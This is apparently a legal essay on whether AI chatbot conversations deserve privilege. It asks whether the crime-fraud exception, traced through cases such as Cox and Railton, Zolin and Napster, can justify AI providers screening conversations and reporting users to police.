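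Robbins thinks an AI privilege would fail this test. In *Jaffee* the Court could point to nearly every state's recognition of a psychotherapist privilege and to a clinical consensus that treatment depends on confidentiality. Nobody has comparable evidence about chatbots, and people already tell them sensitive things without a privilege. He also argues that every recognized privilege requires a trusting human relationship and a recipient with an enforceable duty to keep the secret. A lawyer can lose her license for breaking that duty, but an AI provider is unlicensed and can rewrite its terms. Rakoff adopted the point about human relationships in *Heppner*, citing Robbins' essay.

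Robbins' evidence about candor is incomplete because it covers people who already confide in chatbots and leaves out those who keep quiet for fear of disclosure. His objection about enforceable duties is harder to answer, since a privilege would keep courts from seeing a conversation but would still let the provider use it. He adds that companies could use the privilege to hide their systems from regulators, and that litigants could share damaging material with a chatbot to keep it out of court.

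Instead, Robbins wants legislatures to require confidentiality where people predictably disclose sensitive matters, such as in mental-health support. Statutes would limit how long providers keep conversations and how else they use them, and would provide for independent audits and remedies for violations. They would also allow narrow disclosures, supervised by a judge, when someone's life or safety is at risk. Providers now handle such emergencies alone. So Robbins, a leading opponent of an AI privilege, still wants legal limits on what providers can disclose.

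Roth and Wexler would rely on existing law instead of a new privilege. Courts already extend attorney-client privilege to communications with non-lawyers when those communications are necessary for the client to get legal help. The leading case, *United States v. Kovel* (1961), concerned an accountant, and the court described the test as "necessary, or at least highly useful". Roth and Wexler would apply this test to chatbots. The privilege might cover a client who used one to organize his records for a meeting with his lawyer, or to put his account into words the lawyer could follow. He would not be protected every time he wanted a second opinion on his lawyer's advice.

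The main disagreement is over whether the lawyer must be the one to bring in the helper. Robbins reads *Kovel* as covering only people who assist the lawyer, and Rakoff gave weight to the fact that Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction. Roth and Wexler answer that the *Kovel* court saw no significant difference between an interpreter the lawyer sends a client to and one the client brings along. Their argument is stronger because the court addressed this point directly.

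The test is still demanding. Some courts have held that a helper must be "nearly indispensable", not merely convenient. The classic cases involve lawyers who lacked a skill, such as speaking a foreign language, whereas Roth and Wexler are most concerned about public defenders who lack time. They concede that Heppner might have lost even under their test.

Vyas would start with people who have no lawyer, and who therefore can't use a chatbot to help one. About 42 percent of the civil cases filed in federal district courts in 2021 involved such people. She proposes that courts protect their legal thinking and the chatbot's responses as work product, because this would be simpler than extending attorney-client privilege.

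Only Altman's proposal, of these, would give a privilege to the typical user whom a provider refers to the police. Someone who describes plans for a shooting is not using the chatbot to get help from a lawyer or to prepare a lawsuit, so under the other proposals the crime-fraud exception would have very little privilege to remove. The exception could still matter to someone like Heppner if he won protection for his legal research and prosecutors then alleged that he had used some of it to continue the fraud.

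Under a broad privilege like the one Altman proposed, the exception would matter much more, and it might restrain prosecutors more than it helped providers. If courts treated a provider's report to the police like a lawyer's unauthorized leak, the report would not end the user's privilege, and prosecutors would still have to show that the exception applied before using the conversation at trial.

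### The "all the more so" inference

Most chatbot conversations have no privilege, so a defender of reporting might argue that the law can expose them more easily than conversations with a lawyer. This is correct as a claim about evidence. A user who asked ChatGPT how to hide a body could not keep the exchange from a jury by claiming attorney-client privilege, and prosecutors would not have to prove that he had sought help with a crime. Roth and Wexler, who want more protection for chatbot conversations than most courts have given, agree that such prompts should remain available as evidence.

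But the inference does not extend to what a provider may do on its own. Suppose a man keeps a notebook of burglary plans in a rented storage locker. No privilege covers the notebook, so he must give it up in response to a lawful demand. Police with a warrant can seize it, and prosecutors can read it to a jury. The lack of privilege does not give the storage company a new right to open every locker each night to look for such plans, or to send the police whatever it finds worrying. Whether the company may do those things depends on the rental contract and the laws that protect the customer's property and privacy.

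A storage company can do its job without looking inside a locker, but a chatbot provider's software has to process every message in order to answer it. An automated check therefore intrudes less on a chatbot user than a nightly search would on the man with the locker. This strengthens the case for screening but not for referral, because a chatbot can answer a message without anyone reporting it to the police. In *Heppner* and *Kim* the government had warrants, and in *Kim* OpenAI had to wait while a judge considered the user's objection. A user has no chance to object before a provider makes a referral.

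Courts have also considered users' privacy where no privilege applied. In a copyright case against OpenAI, news publishers asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations. The court limited them to 20 million and restricted how those could be used, and OpenAI was to remove identifying details. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes the district judge's finding that the magistrate judge had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against the relevance of the records. Rakoff cited this ruling in *Heppner* to show that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily disclose to a provider. But in the copyright case, that interest was substantial enough to affect how many conversations OpenAI had to hand over and in what form.

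When a user sued OpenAI over the privacy of her conversations, the company answered that she had consented to terms under which it might disclose her prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). OpenAI would not have needed her consent if the absence of privilege were enough to permit disclosure. A provider that wants to report users can make the same argument, but it is then relying on their agreement rather than the crime-fraud exception.

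### When the provider writes the terms

Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality becomes circular if a provider uses it to justify reporting. The provider writes in its policy that it may disclose conversations. A court concludes from the policy that users cannot expect confidentiality, and so finds no privilege. The provider then defends a disclosure by arguing that the conversation was not privileged. This defense relies on the provider's own policy, and nobody has considered whether the provider should have the right to disclose conversations.

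The court's part of this reasoning is not circular by itself. Someone who tells a secret to a friend after she warns him that she may repeat it can hardly claim that he spoke in confidence. Rakoff could also point out that Anthropic's policy specifically mentioned disclosure in connection with disputes and litigation, the situation Heppner faced.

Yet a right to disclose in some circumstances does not always destroy confidentiality. The professional rule for lawyers also lists exceptions, and courts still treat what clients tell their lawyers as confidential. But the legal profession sets the exceptions for lawyers, while each provider writes its own and can change them. Roth and Wexler argue that the law requires only reasonable steps to keep a communication confidential. A client who confides in an impostor keeps the privilege if he reasonably believed the impostor was a lawyer, and the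 law does not expect clients to study the technical fine print of an online service. On this approach, a disclosure clause would be relevant but would not by itself determine whether a conversation was confidential.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists the effect of a different provider's privacy policy among the questions that *Heppner* left open. A policy that better protected privacy would not have saved Heppner's privilege claim, because Claude is not a lawyer. But the policy could matter when a conversation otherwise qualifies for protection, for example because a lawyer told the client to use the chatbot. A provider could then weaken its users' claim to privilege by adding a sentence to its terms.

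OpenAI has argued for both more and less privacy, depending on who wanted the conversations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reports that in the copyright case OpenAI compared them to email, writing that no court would make Google hand over "millions of irrelevant Gmail messages". In the later privacy suit, it relied on the user's consent to disclosure. The two positions are compatible, since a company can resist a sweeping demand from an opponent and still reserve the right to share particular conversations. But together they would give users privacy from outsiders and little from OpenAI. This is also a problem for Altman's proposed privilege, because the more freedom OpenAI keeps to read and disclose conversations, the more reason a court following Rakoff has to find that they were never confidential.

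Robbins' proposed statutes would remove the circularity, because legislatures would decide when a provider may disclose conversations and the provider could not widen the exceptions by changing its terms. A provider that wanted to report a user would then have to show that the statute allowed it, whether or not the conversation was privileged.

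## What triggers the exception: seeking help with a crime or fraud

If chatbot conversations were privileged, the crime-fraud exception would remove the privilege from only some of the conversations that worry providers. Judges have been defining the conditions for the exception since the nineteenth century, often in cases about debts, business deals and cover-ups. They base these conditions on their view of what lawyers are for.

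### Cox and Railton

The classic statement of the rule comes from an English case, *Regina v Cox and Railton* (1884). A creditor had won a judgment against Railton, who went with his business partner, Cox, to ask a solicitor whether anything could stop the creditor from seizing property. The solicitor told them that Railton could not sign his goods over to Cox, because the two were partners. Railton asked who knew about the partnership; only the two men, the solicitor and his clerks did. Cox and Railton then dissolved the partnership on paper and backdated the document, so that the transfer of Railton's goods to Cox would look valid.

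Prosecutors charged both men with conspiracy to defraud the creditor, and the trial judge let the solicitor testify. The solicitor's testimony was damaging because, according to the document, the partnership was over, but neither man had told him so.

Justice Stephen, writing for the court that reviewed the case, gave two reasons for denying the privilege. First, protecting such conversations could only harm the administration of justice, which the privilege is supposed to serve. Second, a communication that furthers a criminal purpose does not "come into the ordinary scope of professional employment". A solicitor's job is to advise clients on their legal position. Helping a client commit a fraud is not part of that job, even if the solicitor believes he is doing ordinary work.

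Stephen also argued that the opposite rule would have monstrous results. Someone planning treason or murder could safely take legal advice on how to get away with it, and the solicitor "would not be at liberty to give information against his client". This remark is the best support in the exception's early history for linking it to reporting, since Stephen plainly thought that a solicitor who learned of a planned murder should be free to tell someone. But he was illustrating an absurd consequence, and the question before him was whether a solicitor could testify at a trial. His imagined solicitor also learns of the plan from the client rather than by searching for it. At most, the remark supports letting a provider report a planned murder it already knows about. It doesn't support a duty to report or a right to look for such plans.

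### Clark v. United States

The exception first reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Clark v. United States* (1933), a case about a juror. Genevieve Clark sat on the jury in the fraud trial of a businessman named Foshay. When the trial judge asked about her past jobs, she listed several but left out two weeks as a stenographer at Foshay's company. Eleven jurors voted to convict, and Clark voted to acquit. The government then accused her of contempt of court and used what she had said and done in the jury room as evidence. She was convicted and objected that jury deliberations are secret.

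Justice Cardozo assumed for the sake of argument that a privilege protected jury deliberations, and compared it to the attorney-client privilege, which he wrote "takes flight if the relation is abused". A juror's privilege likewise depended on "a genuine relation, honestly created and honestly maintained", and Clark had lied to get on the jury. Because the case concerned a juror, his words about lawyers were dicta, meaning remarks that the decision did not require. Bricker notes in *Revisiting the Crime-Fraud Exception to the Attorney-Client Privilege* that courts still cite them frequently.

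*Clark* therefore helps the defenders of reporting in one respect, because the Supreme Court applied the crime-fraud rule by analogy to a different kind of secret. But Cardozo borrowed a rule about evidence, which allowed a court to hear about particular deliberations once a judge had seen some independent proof of dishonesty. He did not suggest that bailiffs could listen to every jury's deliberations to find dishonest jurors.

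### An exception or a limit

The crime-fraud exception may be a limit on what the privilege covers rather than a true exception to it. Richmond's *Understanding the Crime–Fraud Exception to the Attorney–Client Privilege and Work Product Immunity* quotes a federal court in Virginia that called it an "exclusion" of certain activity from the reach of the privilege. English judges take the same view. In the High Court's *Loudmila Bourlakova Ors v Semen Anufriev Ors* (2026), Justice Richards explained that the privilege never attaches to communications that fall under the exception. This is because clients need to know, when they speak, whether the law protects what they are saying.

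Richmond thinks it makes little practical difference whether a client loses the privilege or never had it, and he is probably right about disputes over documents. But the difference matters when people use the exception to justify reporting by AI providers, because they assume the client had protection and lost it through bad behavior. On the English view, he never had any, because the conversation was not the kind the privilege exists to protect. A defender of reporting would then have to show that the reasons for protecting chatbot users never covered the conversation, rather than simply argue that a dangerous user forfeits his privacy as a dishonest client does.

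It is fairly easy to tell which conversations fall outside a lawyer's relationship with a client, because everyone knows roughly what a lawyer's job is. A chatbot has no comparable job, and people ask it about recipes, grief and tax returns, so it is hard to say which conversations fall outside its relationship with a user. The provider's usage policy could settle this, since it lists forbidden uses, but then the provider would again be deciding how much privacy its users have by writing its own terms.

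### The client's purpose

American courts generally require two things before they apply the exception. The client must have been committing or intending to commit a crime or fraud when he consulted the lawyer. The communication must also have been in furtherance of that crime or fraud, meaning that it advanced it or that the client intended it to.

The exception depends on the client's purpose, so it can apply even when the lawyer is entirely innocent. Richmond describes two stock traders who had misused inside knowledge of coming trades. When a regulator began to investigate, they misled their lawyer so that he would mislead the regulator. The lawyer apparently did not know what they were doing, but a federal appeals court held that the exception applied. Justice Hoffmann made the same point when he restated Stephen's rule in *Chandler v Church* (1987).

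Conversely, a lawyer's wrongdoing does not remove an honest client's privilege. *In re Grand Jury Proceedings*, a brief to the Supreme Court by Clement, Fisher and Gannon, describes a lawyer who had told a client to lie to a grand jury. Prosecutors wanted to question him about his dealings with another client and with a second lawyer, who represented a separate group. The appeals court allowed the questions about the other client but left the group's privilege in place, because there was "scant evidence" that its members had used their own lawyer to further a crime.

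This part of the rule would carry over to chatbots fairly easily, because the user's purpose would be enough to trigger the exception, whether or not the chatbot understood what the user was planning. But that purpose would be hard to establish from a few lines of text.

The client must also have the criminal purpose at the time of the conversation. Richmond gives the example of a client who asks his lawyer how close he can come to breaking the law without doing so. A year later, the client decides to break the law and uses the lawyer's advice to do it. Richmond says the conversation remains privileged because the client had no criminal purpose when he asked.

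### In furtherance

A client does not trigger the exception merely by telling his lawyer that he intends to commit a crime, or by asking whether a plan is legal. In another of Richmond's examples, a man describes an illegal plan to a lawyer, who tells him that it is against the law. He then describes the same plan to a second lawyer, who wrongly tells him that it is legal. Both conversations stay privileged even though the man meant to go ahead all along, because an opinion on whether an act is lawful does not help anyone to carry it out. Similarly, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Litigation privilege for non-litigants*, the English Court of Appeal has held that seeking advice on whether conduct is legal is not an abuse of the relationship between lawyer and client.

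Asking about the law is harder to distinguish from seeking help with a crime or fraud than these examples suggest. Cox and Railton also asked a legal question, and the solicitor gave them a correct and discouraging answer. They could use it because they learned from it which fact they had to fake. The same question may therefore be privileged if the client wants to know his legal position, but not if he wants to learn how to disguise what he is doing.

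Courts also require a close link between the communication and the crime. It isn't enough that a conversation is about the crime, would be relevant evidence of it, or took place while the client was committing it. Richmond illustrates this with *In re Grand Jury Matter #3*, in which prosecutors suspected a business owner, "Doe", of pretending he had sold his company years earlier so that he could settle a lawsuit cheaply. His tax returns still listed him as the owner. His lawyer emailed him about correcting his records to match the story. Doe forwarded the email to his accountant to discuss it, but he never amended the returns.

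The appeals court accepted that there was ample evidence of the fraud but still protected the email. It reasoned that Doe had thought about using his lawyer's work to further the fraud but had not done so. The judges compared the requirement of actual use to the rule in some conspiracy cases that someone must take a step toward the crime, which keeps courts from punishing people for their thoughts. The case concerned work product, for which the exception depends on how the client used the material. For an ordinary conversation with a lawyer, intending to use the advice for a crime or fraud can be enough.

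The exception also does not apply if a client asks for help with a fraud but the lawyer talks him out of it and he drops the plan. Courts treat this as the lawyer-client relationship working as it should. They can recognize such cases because they usually review the events afterward, when it is clear whether the client went ahead. Richmond notes that the proof of furtherance is typically something the client or lawyer did after the consultation.

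A provider does not have this advantage. ChatGPT refuses requests for help with violence, as a decent lawyer would, and some users presumably give up at that point. But to prevent an attack, the provider has to decide whether to call the police before anyone knows whether the user has given up.

### Past crimes and cover-ups

Conversations about finished crimes stay privileged, as the shop owner's would have if she had consulted her lawyer only after taking the loan. Richmond quotes the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, which supports letting clients prepare a defense in confidence even though courts will lose some evidence of past acts. Stephen drew a similar line between a client who seeks advice after a crime to defend himself and one who seeks it beforehand to get help committing it, though he warned that timing would not always settle the matter.

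Hiding an old crime can be a new crime. If a client who has robbed a bank asks his lawyer how to defend him, the conversation is privileged. But the privilege doesn't cover asking how to get rid of the gun, because he would then be seeking help with a new crime, for which the robbery is only the motive.

Several recent cases involved concealment. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) describes a June 2026 dispute over four documents that Meta had partly blacked out in the federal litigation about social media addiction. All four dated from after the lawsuits began. The court identified the wrong as spoliation, the destruction of evidence, and noted that other courts had denied privilege to lawyers' advice to destroy it. In another case, a federal judge in Washington ordered the private equity firm KKR to give the Justice Department its communications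 with the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. Janey's *Crime‑Fraud Exception* explains that courts can order this when there is evidence that a client used the communications to further or conceal misconduct.

*Definition and Application the Crime-Fraud Exception to A-C Privilege* (Berman, 2025) reports that in *Burge v. Teva Pharmaceuticals*, a federal judge in Kansas privately read 46 documents and then ordered the release of passages withheld as privileged. In all three disputes, someone was already litigating or investigating, and the argument was over specific documents.

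### Beyond crime and fraud

Many American courts have applied the exception to wrongs other than crimes and frauds. Richmond lists cases applying it to breach of fiduciary duty, gross negligence, an insurer's bad faith, intentional infliction of emotional distress, and an employer's false reasons for firing someone in breach of discrimination law. One court applied it to a bank that had wrongly kept a customer from his money. Some of these acts are torts, civil wrongs for which the victim can sue, and some involve no lie. A widely used definition of attorney-client privilege, from *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp.*, excludes communications made "for the purpose of committing a crime or tort".

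Even where a court requires fraud, the fraud need not have succeeded. In a Maine case that Richmond describes, a buyer named Coulombe allegedly promised a company the job of managing a golf course while secretly looking for another manager. He argued that his conversations with his lawyers were privileged because the company had not shown that it was justified in relying on his promises, as it would have to in a lawsuit for fraud. The state's highest court disagreed, ruling it was enough that he had planned to deceive the company and expected it to believe him.

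Other formulations are narrower. The Restatement's own version and California's evidence code cover crime or fraud but not torts in general. Courts have also refused to extend the exception. In *Lewis v. Crochet*, a federal appeals court declined to apply it in a dispute involving Louisiana's public records law, where the plaintiff wanted documents from a university's 2013 investigation. The American Bar Association's *No Fraud Detected* (2025) reports that leaders of its litigation section agreed with the ruling.

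How far the exception should reach is still disputed. A trial court in Washington, D.C., ordered Meta and Instagram to produce material that the court had found to be covered by the exception. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that supported Meta in the case, calls this an "expansion" of the rule. In July 2026, the local appeals court declined to intervene because it found no clear and indisputable error. That standard is hard to meet, so the refusal does not mean that the appeals judges agreed with the trial court's ruling.

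English courts now speak of "iniquity" instead of crime or fraud. In *Bourlakova*, Richards relied on an earlier ruling that extends the principle to underhand conduct equivalent to fraud, if it breaches a duty of good faith or is contrary to public policy or the interests of justice. The client does not have to be dishonest for the exception to apply. In one older case, a farmer who owed money to Barclays Bank transferred assets for less than they were worth to keep them from the bank. He lost his privilege even though he argued that he had done nothing dishonest and had openly taken advice on how to do it lawfully.

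The English principle has limits too. Persuading someone to break a contract or wrongfully interfering with their goods is not iniquitous enough to trigger it. The iniquity must also take the client's dealings with the lawyer outside the "ordinary run" of such work, or abuse an otherwise normal lawyer-client relationship. A client who knowingly has his lawyer present a false story in court usually keeps his privilege, because presenting a client's account is an ordinary part of a trial lawyer's work. Without this rule, a court could hardly protect the privilege of any defendant it suspected of lying.

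*Bourlakova* itself shows how cautious English judges can be. Two women fighting over a fortune of more than $3 billion had hired investigators, who obtained some of their opponents' confidential and privileged documents. One Essex Court's *High Court dismisses iniquity application* (2026) reports that Richards found no iniquity, partly because the women and their solicitors believed the investigators were acting lawfully. He also worried that a broad rule would have a "chilling effect" on people who investigate suspected fraud.

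Some applications succeed. In *Foundation Stimm v King & Spalding International LLP & Anor* (2025), a businessman named Trimmatis had secretly been on both sides of the £33.5 million sale of a London hotel. The High Court held that some categories of documents about the sale were not privileged, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *High Court finds iniquity exception to privilege applied* points out that this did not expose everything his lawyers held. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The iniquity exception to legal privilege* (2025) calls the decision a rare example of a successful application.

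In Canada, the Ontario Court of Appeal ruled in 2026 that the exception applies in civil as well as criminal cases, according to Law Times' *Crime-fraud exception to solicitor-client privilege applies in both criminal and civil cases*. But the court refused to apply it in that case, where several companies wanted to see a man's payments to his lawyers.

Judges disagree about which kinds of wrong count, but under all of these versions, a minor wrong that counts removes the privilege as completely as a serious one. This follows from Stephen's reasoning, because helping a client cheat one creditor is no more part of a solicitor's job than helping him commit murder. So a purpose that defeats a lawyer's privilege is not necessarily bad enough to defeat an AI user's privacy.

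### Five messages

To see how the exception differs from the providers' criteria, suppose that five people each send one message in confidence to their own lawyer, and five others send the same messages to ChatGPT. The last column of the table applies the narrow standard in OpenAI's safety notice, requiring an imminent and credible danger to others.

| Message | Would the exception defeat privilege? | Would OpenAI's notice support a referral? |
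|---|---|---|
| A novelist asks what mistake would expose a character who poisons her husband | No, she plans no crime | No |
| A man asks whether he may legally carry a rifle at Saturday's rally | No, if he only wants to know the law | No, without other signs of danger |
| A man admits that he burned his former partner's car last month and asks what charges he faces | No, the crime is over | No, unless he seems likely to attack again |
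| A man writes that he will shoot his manager at work tomorrow | Generally no, he seeks no help | Yes, if reviewers find it credible |
| A man writes that he will burn down a named clinic on Friday and asks for help with a false alibi | Yes | Yes, if reviewers find it credible |

The exception doesn't apply to the novelist, whose message might not be privileged anyway, because the privilege covers only requests for legal help and she is asking for help with a plot. The man with the rifle is harder to judge. If he means to open fire at the rally and wants to know how close he can get before the police are allowed to stop him, he resembles Cox and Railton more than a law-abiding gun owner. If the man who burned the car also asks how to clean the petrol off his clothes, that request loses its protection because it is part of a cover-up, though his admission might keep its protection.

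Screening covers more conversations than either the exception or OpenAI's standard for referral. Mentions of poison, a rifle or arson might each trigger a flag, so a reviewer could read the messages of the novelist, the man going to the rally and the man who burned the car, though neither standard would justify disclosing any of them. By contrast, nobody routinely checks a lawyer's files for signs of crime.

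The man who threatens his manager is the clearest mismatch. His case is probably the most urgent of the five, but the exception generally does not apply because he does not want help. However, Stephen's rule also denied privilege to communications that are "criminal in themselves", and Torys' *Ontario Court of Appeal weighs in on the bounds of solicitor-client privilege* (2026) describes Canadian law in similar terms. A threat could therefore lose privilege if sending it is itself a crime, as Florida prosecutors say of the message to Claude about the sheriff's office. But a client who tells his lawyer in confidence that he wants to kill someone has not usually committed a crime by saying so.

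The known referrals look more like this man's message than a request for help. In the Florida case and the threat against Anthropic's chief executive, press accounts describe users who announced an attack rather than asked how to carry one out. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether most of its referrals also involve threats, but its standard does not require a request for help. The crime-fraud exception is therefore a poor basis for reporting users who only make threats, and a therapist's duty to protect fits those cases better.

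Conversely, the exception covers small frauds that OpenAI would have no reason to report under its notice. Cox and Railton, for example, tried to cheat one creditor. OpenAI would also have no reason to report a manager who wants to fire an employee because of her race and asks ChatGPT to invent a respectable reason. Some American courts would apply the exception if he asked his lawyer for this. His conduct is illegal and harmful, but it is not serious misuse. If providers could report every user whose purpose would defeat attorney-client privilege, they could report him and anyone who asked for help padding an insurance claim.

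A defender of reporting could answer that she would use the exception only where the two standards overlap, as in the planned fire at the clinic. There the user seeks help, the harm is grave, the target is known, and few people would object to calling the police. But most of the reasons for calling concern the danger to the people in the clinic. Those reasons would be just as strong if the man had announced the fire without asking for an alibi, and that request is the only fact that triggers the exception.

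## Who decides that the exception applies, and on what evidence

The man who asked his lawyer for help with a false alibi would lose his privilege only if someone could show a court what he had asked. The best evidence is usually the conversation itself, which the client refuses to disclose. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court set out when a judge may privately examine such a conversation to decide whether the exception applies. AI providers face a similar problem but handle it very differently.

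### The Scientology tapes

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was investigating the tax returns of L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of the Church of Scientology. It demanded 51 documents held by a Los Angeles court from a lawsuit between the church and a former member, Gerald Armstrong. The documents included two tapes of conversations between lawyers and clients. Armstrong had got the tapes from Hubbard's secretary, who thought they were blank. The church claimed privilege. The IRS argued that the conversations furthered a future crime or fraud, and asked a federal judge to listen to the tapes. It also gave the judge partial transcripts it had lawfully obtained from a confidential source.

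The judge decided from these excerpts alone. They tended to show past fraud but gave "no clear indication" that anyone was planning more, so the tapes stayed privileged. The appeals court reached the same result under a stricter rule, which required the IRS to have evidence independent of the conversations. That rule apparently excluded even the transcripts.

The Supreme Court rejected that requirement. The church relied on a federal rule that makes judges respect privileges even while deciding whether one exists. Justice Blackmun answered that this reading would make the exception almost impossible to prove. He also pointed out that a judge's private review does not end the privilege. If the judge finds that the exception does not apply, the other side never gets the material.

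But the Court did not want judges to review conversations whenever an opponent asked. Routine review would discourage clients from speaking openly and burden judges with large records, and it might deny people due process. Blackmun saw no reason to permit "groundless fishing expeditions" with judges as unwitting agents. Even the government's lawyer reluctantly conceded that a judge with no reason to suspect a crime or fraud should not read documents just because the government begged.

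A party that wants the judge to review the material must first present facts that would support a reasonable person's good-faith belief that the review may reveal evidence that the exception applies. This is a low threshold, because the belief concerns only what the judge might find. Even if the party meets it, the judge can decide not to review the material, and should consider how much of it there is, how much it matters to the case, and how likely it is to establish that the exception applies. The judge can also wait for other evidence before deciding.

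The IRS had to meet the threshold before the judge could play the tapes, so it could not meet it by having the judge play them. It also could not use anything a court had already ruled privileged. It could use any other relevant evidence it had obtained lawfully, even if that evidence revealed part of the conversations. The IRS could therefore use the transcripts unless a court found them privileged, and no lower court had yet considered whether they were.

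### How sure the judge must be

Blackmun wrote that defeating the privilege takes more evidence than obtaining a private review, but he declined to decide how much more. *Clark* had required a "prima facie case", and Blackmun acknowledged that the phrase had caused confusion. Berman reports that the judge in the *Burge* case in Kansas noted that higher courts had still not settled the exact amount of proof required.

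The federal appeals courts have adopted several standards. In the grand jury case about a lawyer who told a client to lie, the First Circuit asked whether there was "a reasonable basis to believe" that the client had used the lawyer to foster a crime or fraud. This required more than speculation or a "distant likelihood", but the crime or fraud did not have to be more likely than not. The Second Circuit (2025) requires probable cause, and upheld an order for documents from a lawyer who had represented a public company and its former chief executive. Richmond considers the two standards identical or nearly identical, while Law360's *Revisiting The Crime Fraud Exception After Key Trump Cases* (2024) describes probable cause as arguably more demanding.

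The leading decision for a higher standard of proof is the Ninth Circuit's *In re Napster, Inc. Copyright Litigation* (2007). Music companies had sued Bertelsmann, a German media group that had lent about $85 million to the file-sharing service Napster. They wanted Bertelsmann's conversations with its lawyers about one $50 million loan. They argued that Bertelsmann had disguised a purchase of control as a loan and had hidden an agreement that let Napster spend up to $10 million of the money on litigation. The trial judge called the standard "quite lenient", thought she needed to consider only the music companies' evidence, and ordered disclosure.

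The Ninth Circuit reversed her order. It held that in civil cases both sides may present evidence, and that the party seeking disclosure must prove that the exception more likely than not applies, a standard called "preponderance of the evidence". It found the music companies' evidence too weak even if all of it was true, so they might have lost under a lower standard too. The court kept its lower standard of "more than suspicion but less than a preponderance" for grand juries, which decide whether to bring criminal charges.

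In their 2005 brief, Clement and colleagues argued that the appeals courts' standards differed only in wording, since all of them allowed disclosure on less than a preponderance of the evidence. Several courts had made similar remarks. But the brief concerned a grand jury case and predated *Napster* by two years.

The choice of standard can decide a case. Take the shop owner who borrowed against invoices her lawyer had drafted, and suppose nobody else knows what she told him. A former clerk testifies that the goods never existed. The owner produces a supplier's letter describing a real order that fell through. The judge thinks there is a 40 percent chance she used the lawyer to commit fraud. In a grand jury investigation under the First Circuit's standard, that would probably be a reasonable basis, and the lawyer would have to testify. In a civil suit under *Napster*, 40 percent is not enough,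 and the conversation stays secret. Under either standard, the clerk's testimony would probably meet *Zolin*'s threshold, so the judge could read the lawyer's file, which might settle the question.

Hearing the other side can matter as much as the standard of proof. In January 2024, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware issued a long opinion on a request to apply the exception. After receiving a witness's deposition and further briefs, it found that the defendants had given "a reasonable explanation" and that the plaintiffs had not established the exception by a preponderance of the evidence.

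Judges can also disagree about the same documents. In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Yvonne Williams applied the exception to internal messages that Meta had partly blacked out. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) reports her finding that lawyers had advised employees to amend research to reduce the company's legal liability. She did not address whether anyone had followed the advice.

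The Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that Peter Kang, a federal magistrate judge in California, refused to apply the exception to the same four documents. After reading them privately, he found that nobody had destroyed evidence, because Meta still had the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice. Berman adds that Kang ordered Meta to produce those versions and let the plaintiffs try again if the earlier versions turned out not to exist. Kang noted that the two courts applied different legal standards, but he relied mainly on the surviving versions.

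A provider's reviewers will also disagree about hard cases. Unlike those reviewers, Williams and Kang gave reasons that outsiders can compare, and Meta could ask a higher court to intervene.

### A provider's process beside a court's

A defender of the providers could argue that they already follow a process like the one in *Zolin*. An automated flag gives the initial grounds for suspicion, a reviewer then reads the conversation, and the company discloses it only if the reviewer finds enough evidence. The flag comes from the conversation itself, but *Zolin* does not require evidence from outside the communication.

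This is a fair answer to the objection about the source of the evidence, but not to the one about fishing expeditions. The IRS was already investigating Hubbard when it asked for the tapes, whereas a provider uses software to examine conversations and find out whom to suspect. Cheon and colleagues likewise contrast provider monitoring with warrants and emergency requests, in which suspicion comes first.

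*Zolin* offers some support for automated screening. Blackmun set a low threshold for a judge's private review partly because such review intrudes less than disclosure to the other side. Software screening that involves no human reader arguably intrudes even less, so it might need little or no prior suspicion. By the same reasoning, the company should need more evidence before a person reads the conversation, and still more before the police do.

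The companies' published standards mostly don't rise in this way. According to Cheon and colleagues, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft allow disclosure based on a belief or good-faith belief. Under *Zolin*, a reasonable person's good-faith belief allows only a judge to see the material. The comparison is rough because the judge's threshold concerns what a review might reveal, while the companies' beliefs concern matters such as whether disclosure is needed to prevent harm. OpenAI's "imminent and credible" standard is stricter, but it doesn't specify how probable an attack must be.

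Courts also examine far less material than a provider monitoring its users' conversations would. Richmond notes that a client must claim privilege for each communication and that the judge must examine each one separately. *Zolin* was about two tapes. By July 2025, about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT, according to research that Cheon and colleagues cite.

Unlike a judge, who normally has no stake in the result, a provider may be sued if it fails to report an attacker, as OpenAI has been in the Tumbler Ridge case. A user it reports by mistake may never find out, and so can't complain. The provider therefore has a reason to report in doubtful cases. Its staff may have read hundreds of threatening conversations, while a judge may rarely see one. That experience is a good reason to let them make the first assessment, though it doesn't make them neutral.

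Clients can usually contest a crime-fraud claim. In civil cases they can do so in open court, as Bricker's *Revisiting the Crime-Fraud Exception* (2009) points out. Some can also appeal before the lawyer discloses anything. Jennings describes a grand jury case in which a judge limited the clients' access to the private review, but suspended the order requiring their lawyer to testify until the appeal was over. In the Second Circuit's 2025 case, the former chief executive could appeal at once because the order was addressed to his lawyers, and the court does not expect lawyers to "be held in contempt to protect a client's privilege" (quoted in BCLP's *Crime-fraud exception destroys privilege for communications between former CEO of public company*, 2025).

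Grand jury cases are much less open. The government may give the judge evidence that the client never sees and so cannot rebut. Clement and colleagues defended this practice as well settled. The client in their case could not even interview his former lawyer about the events, but he knew the government wanted the testimony and could argue against it before two courts. The second group of clients also appealed, and they kept their privilege. A user whom a provider reports has no comparable chance to object beforehand and no guarantee of being told afterward.

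A judge can also restrict what happens to the material after disclosure. The trial judge in *Zolin* released five other documents to the IRS, but barred it from passing them to other agencies unless it sought a criminal tax prosecution or obtained a court order. The Supreme Court divided evenly on whether judges have this power, which left the restriction in place. An AI provider can choose what to send to the police but has no power to stop them from sharing it.

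### Whether a judge could act in time

One objection is that court procedure is too slow to stop an attack. The dispute over the Scientology tapes reached the Supreme Court more than four years after the IRS issued its summons. If a man writes at midnight that he will shoot his manager in the morning, nobody should wait for briefs from both sides, and warning him that he is being reported might make him act sooner.

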